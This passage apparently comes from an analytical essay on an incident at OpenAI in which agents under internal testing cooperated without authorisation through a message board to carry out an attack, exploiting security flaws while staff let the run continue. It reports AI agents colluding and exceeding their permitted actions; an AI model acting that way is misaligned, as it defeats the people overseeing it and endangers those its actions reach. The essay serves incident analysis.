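Harm from a company's own testing can fit more than one category. Rules about misuse mostly cover customers, and safety checks before release come too late if the danger arises during the checks. OpenAI's main model was never meant for release, and the protections the company used for its customers didn't apply to it.

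Harm that builds up across many agents can also fit more than one category. Alignment researchers can study why one agent joined the attack, and security specialists can study the flaws it used, but the message board made the group more capable than any single member. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks, and thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from that training. A test of a single agent might not have revealed the problem.

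Organisational negligence is the easiest problem to overlook, because it falls between all three categories. Machine-learning researchers can try to make agents give up on impossible tasks, security specialists can build a better sandbox, and economists can study the race, but none of them would necessarily ask why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Safety engineers and accident investigators would ask, but OpenAI kept that question for its own review.
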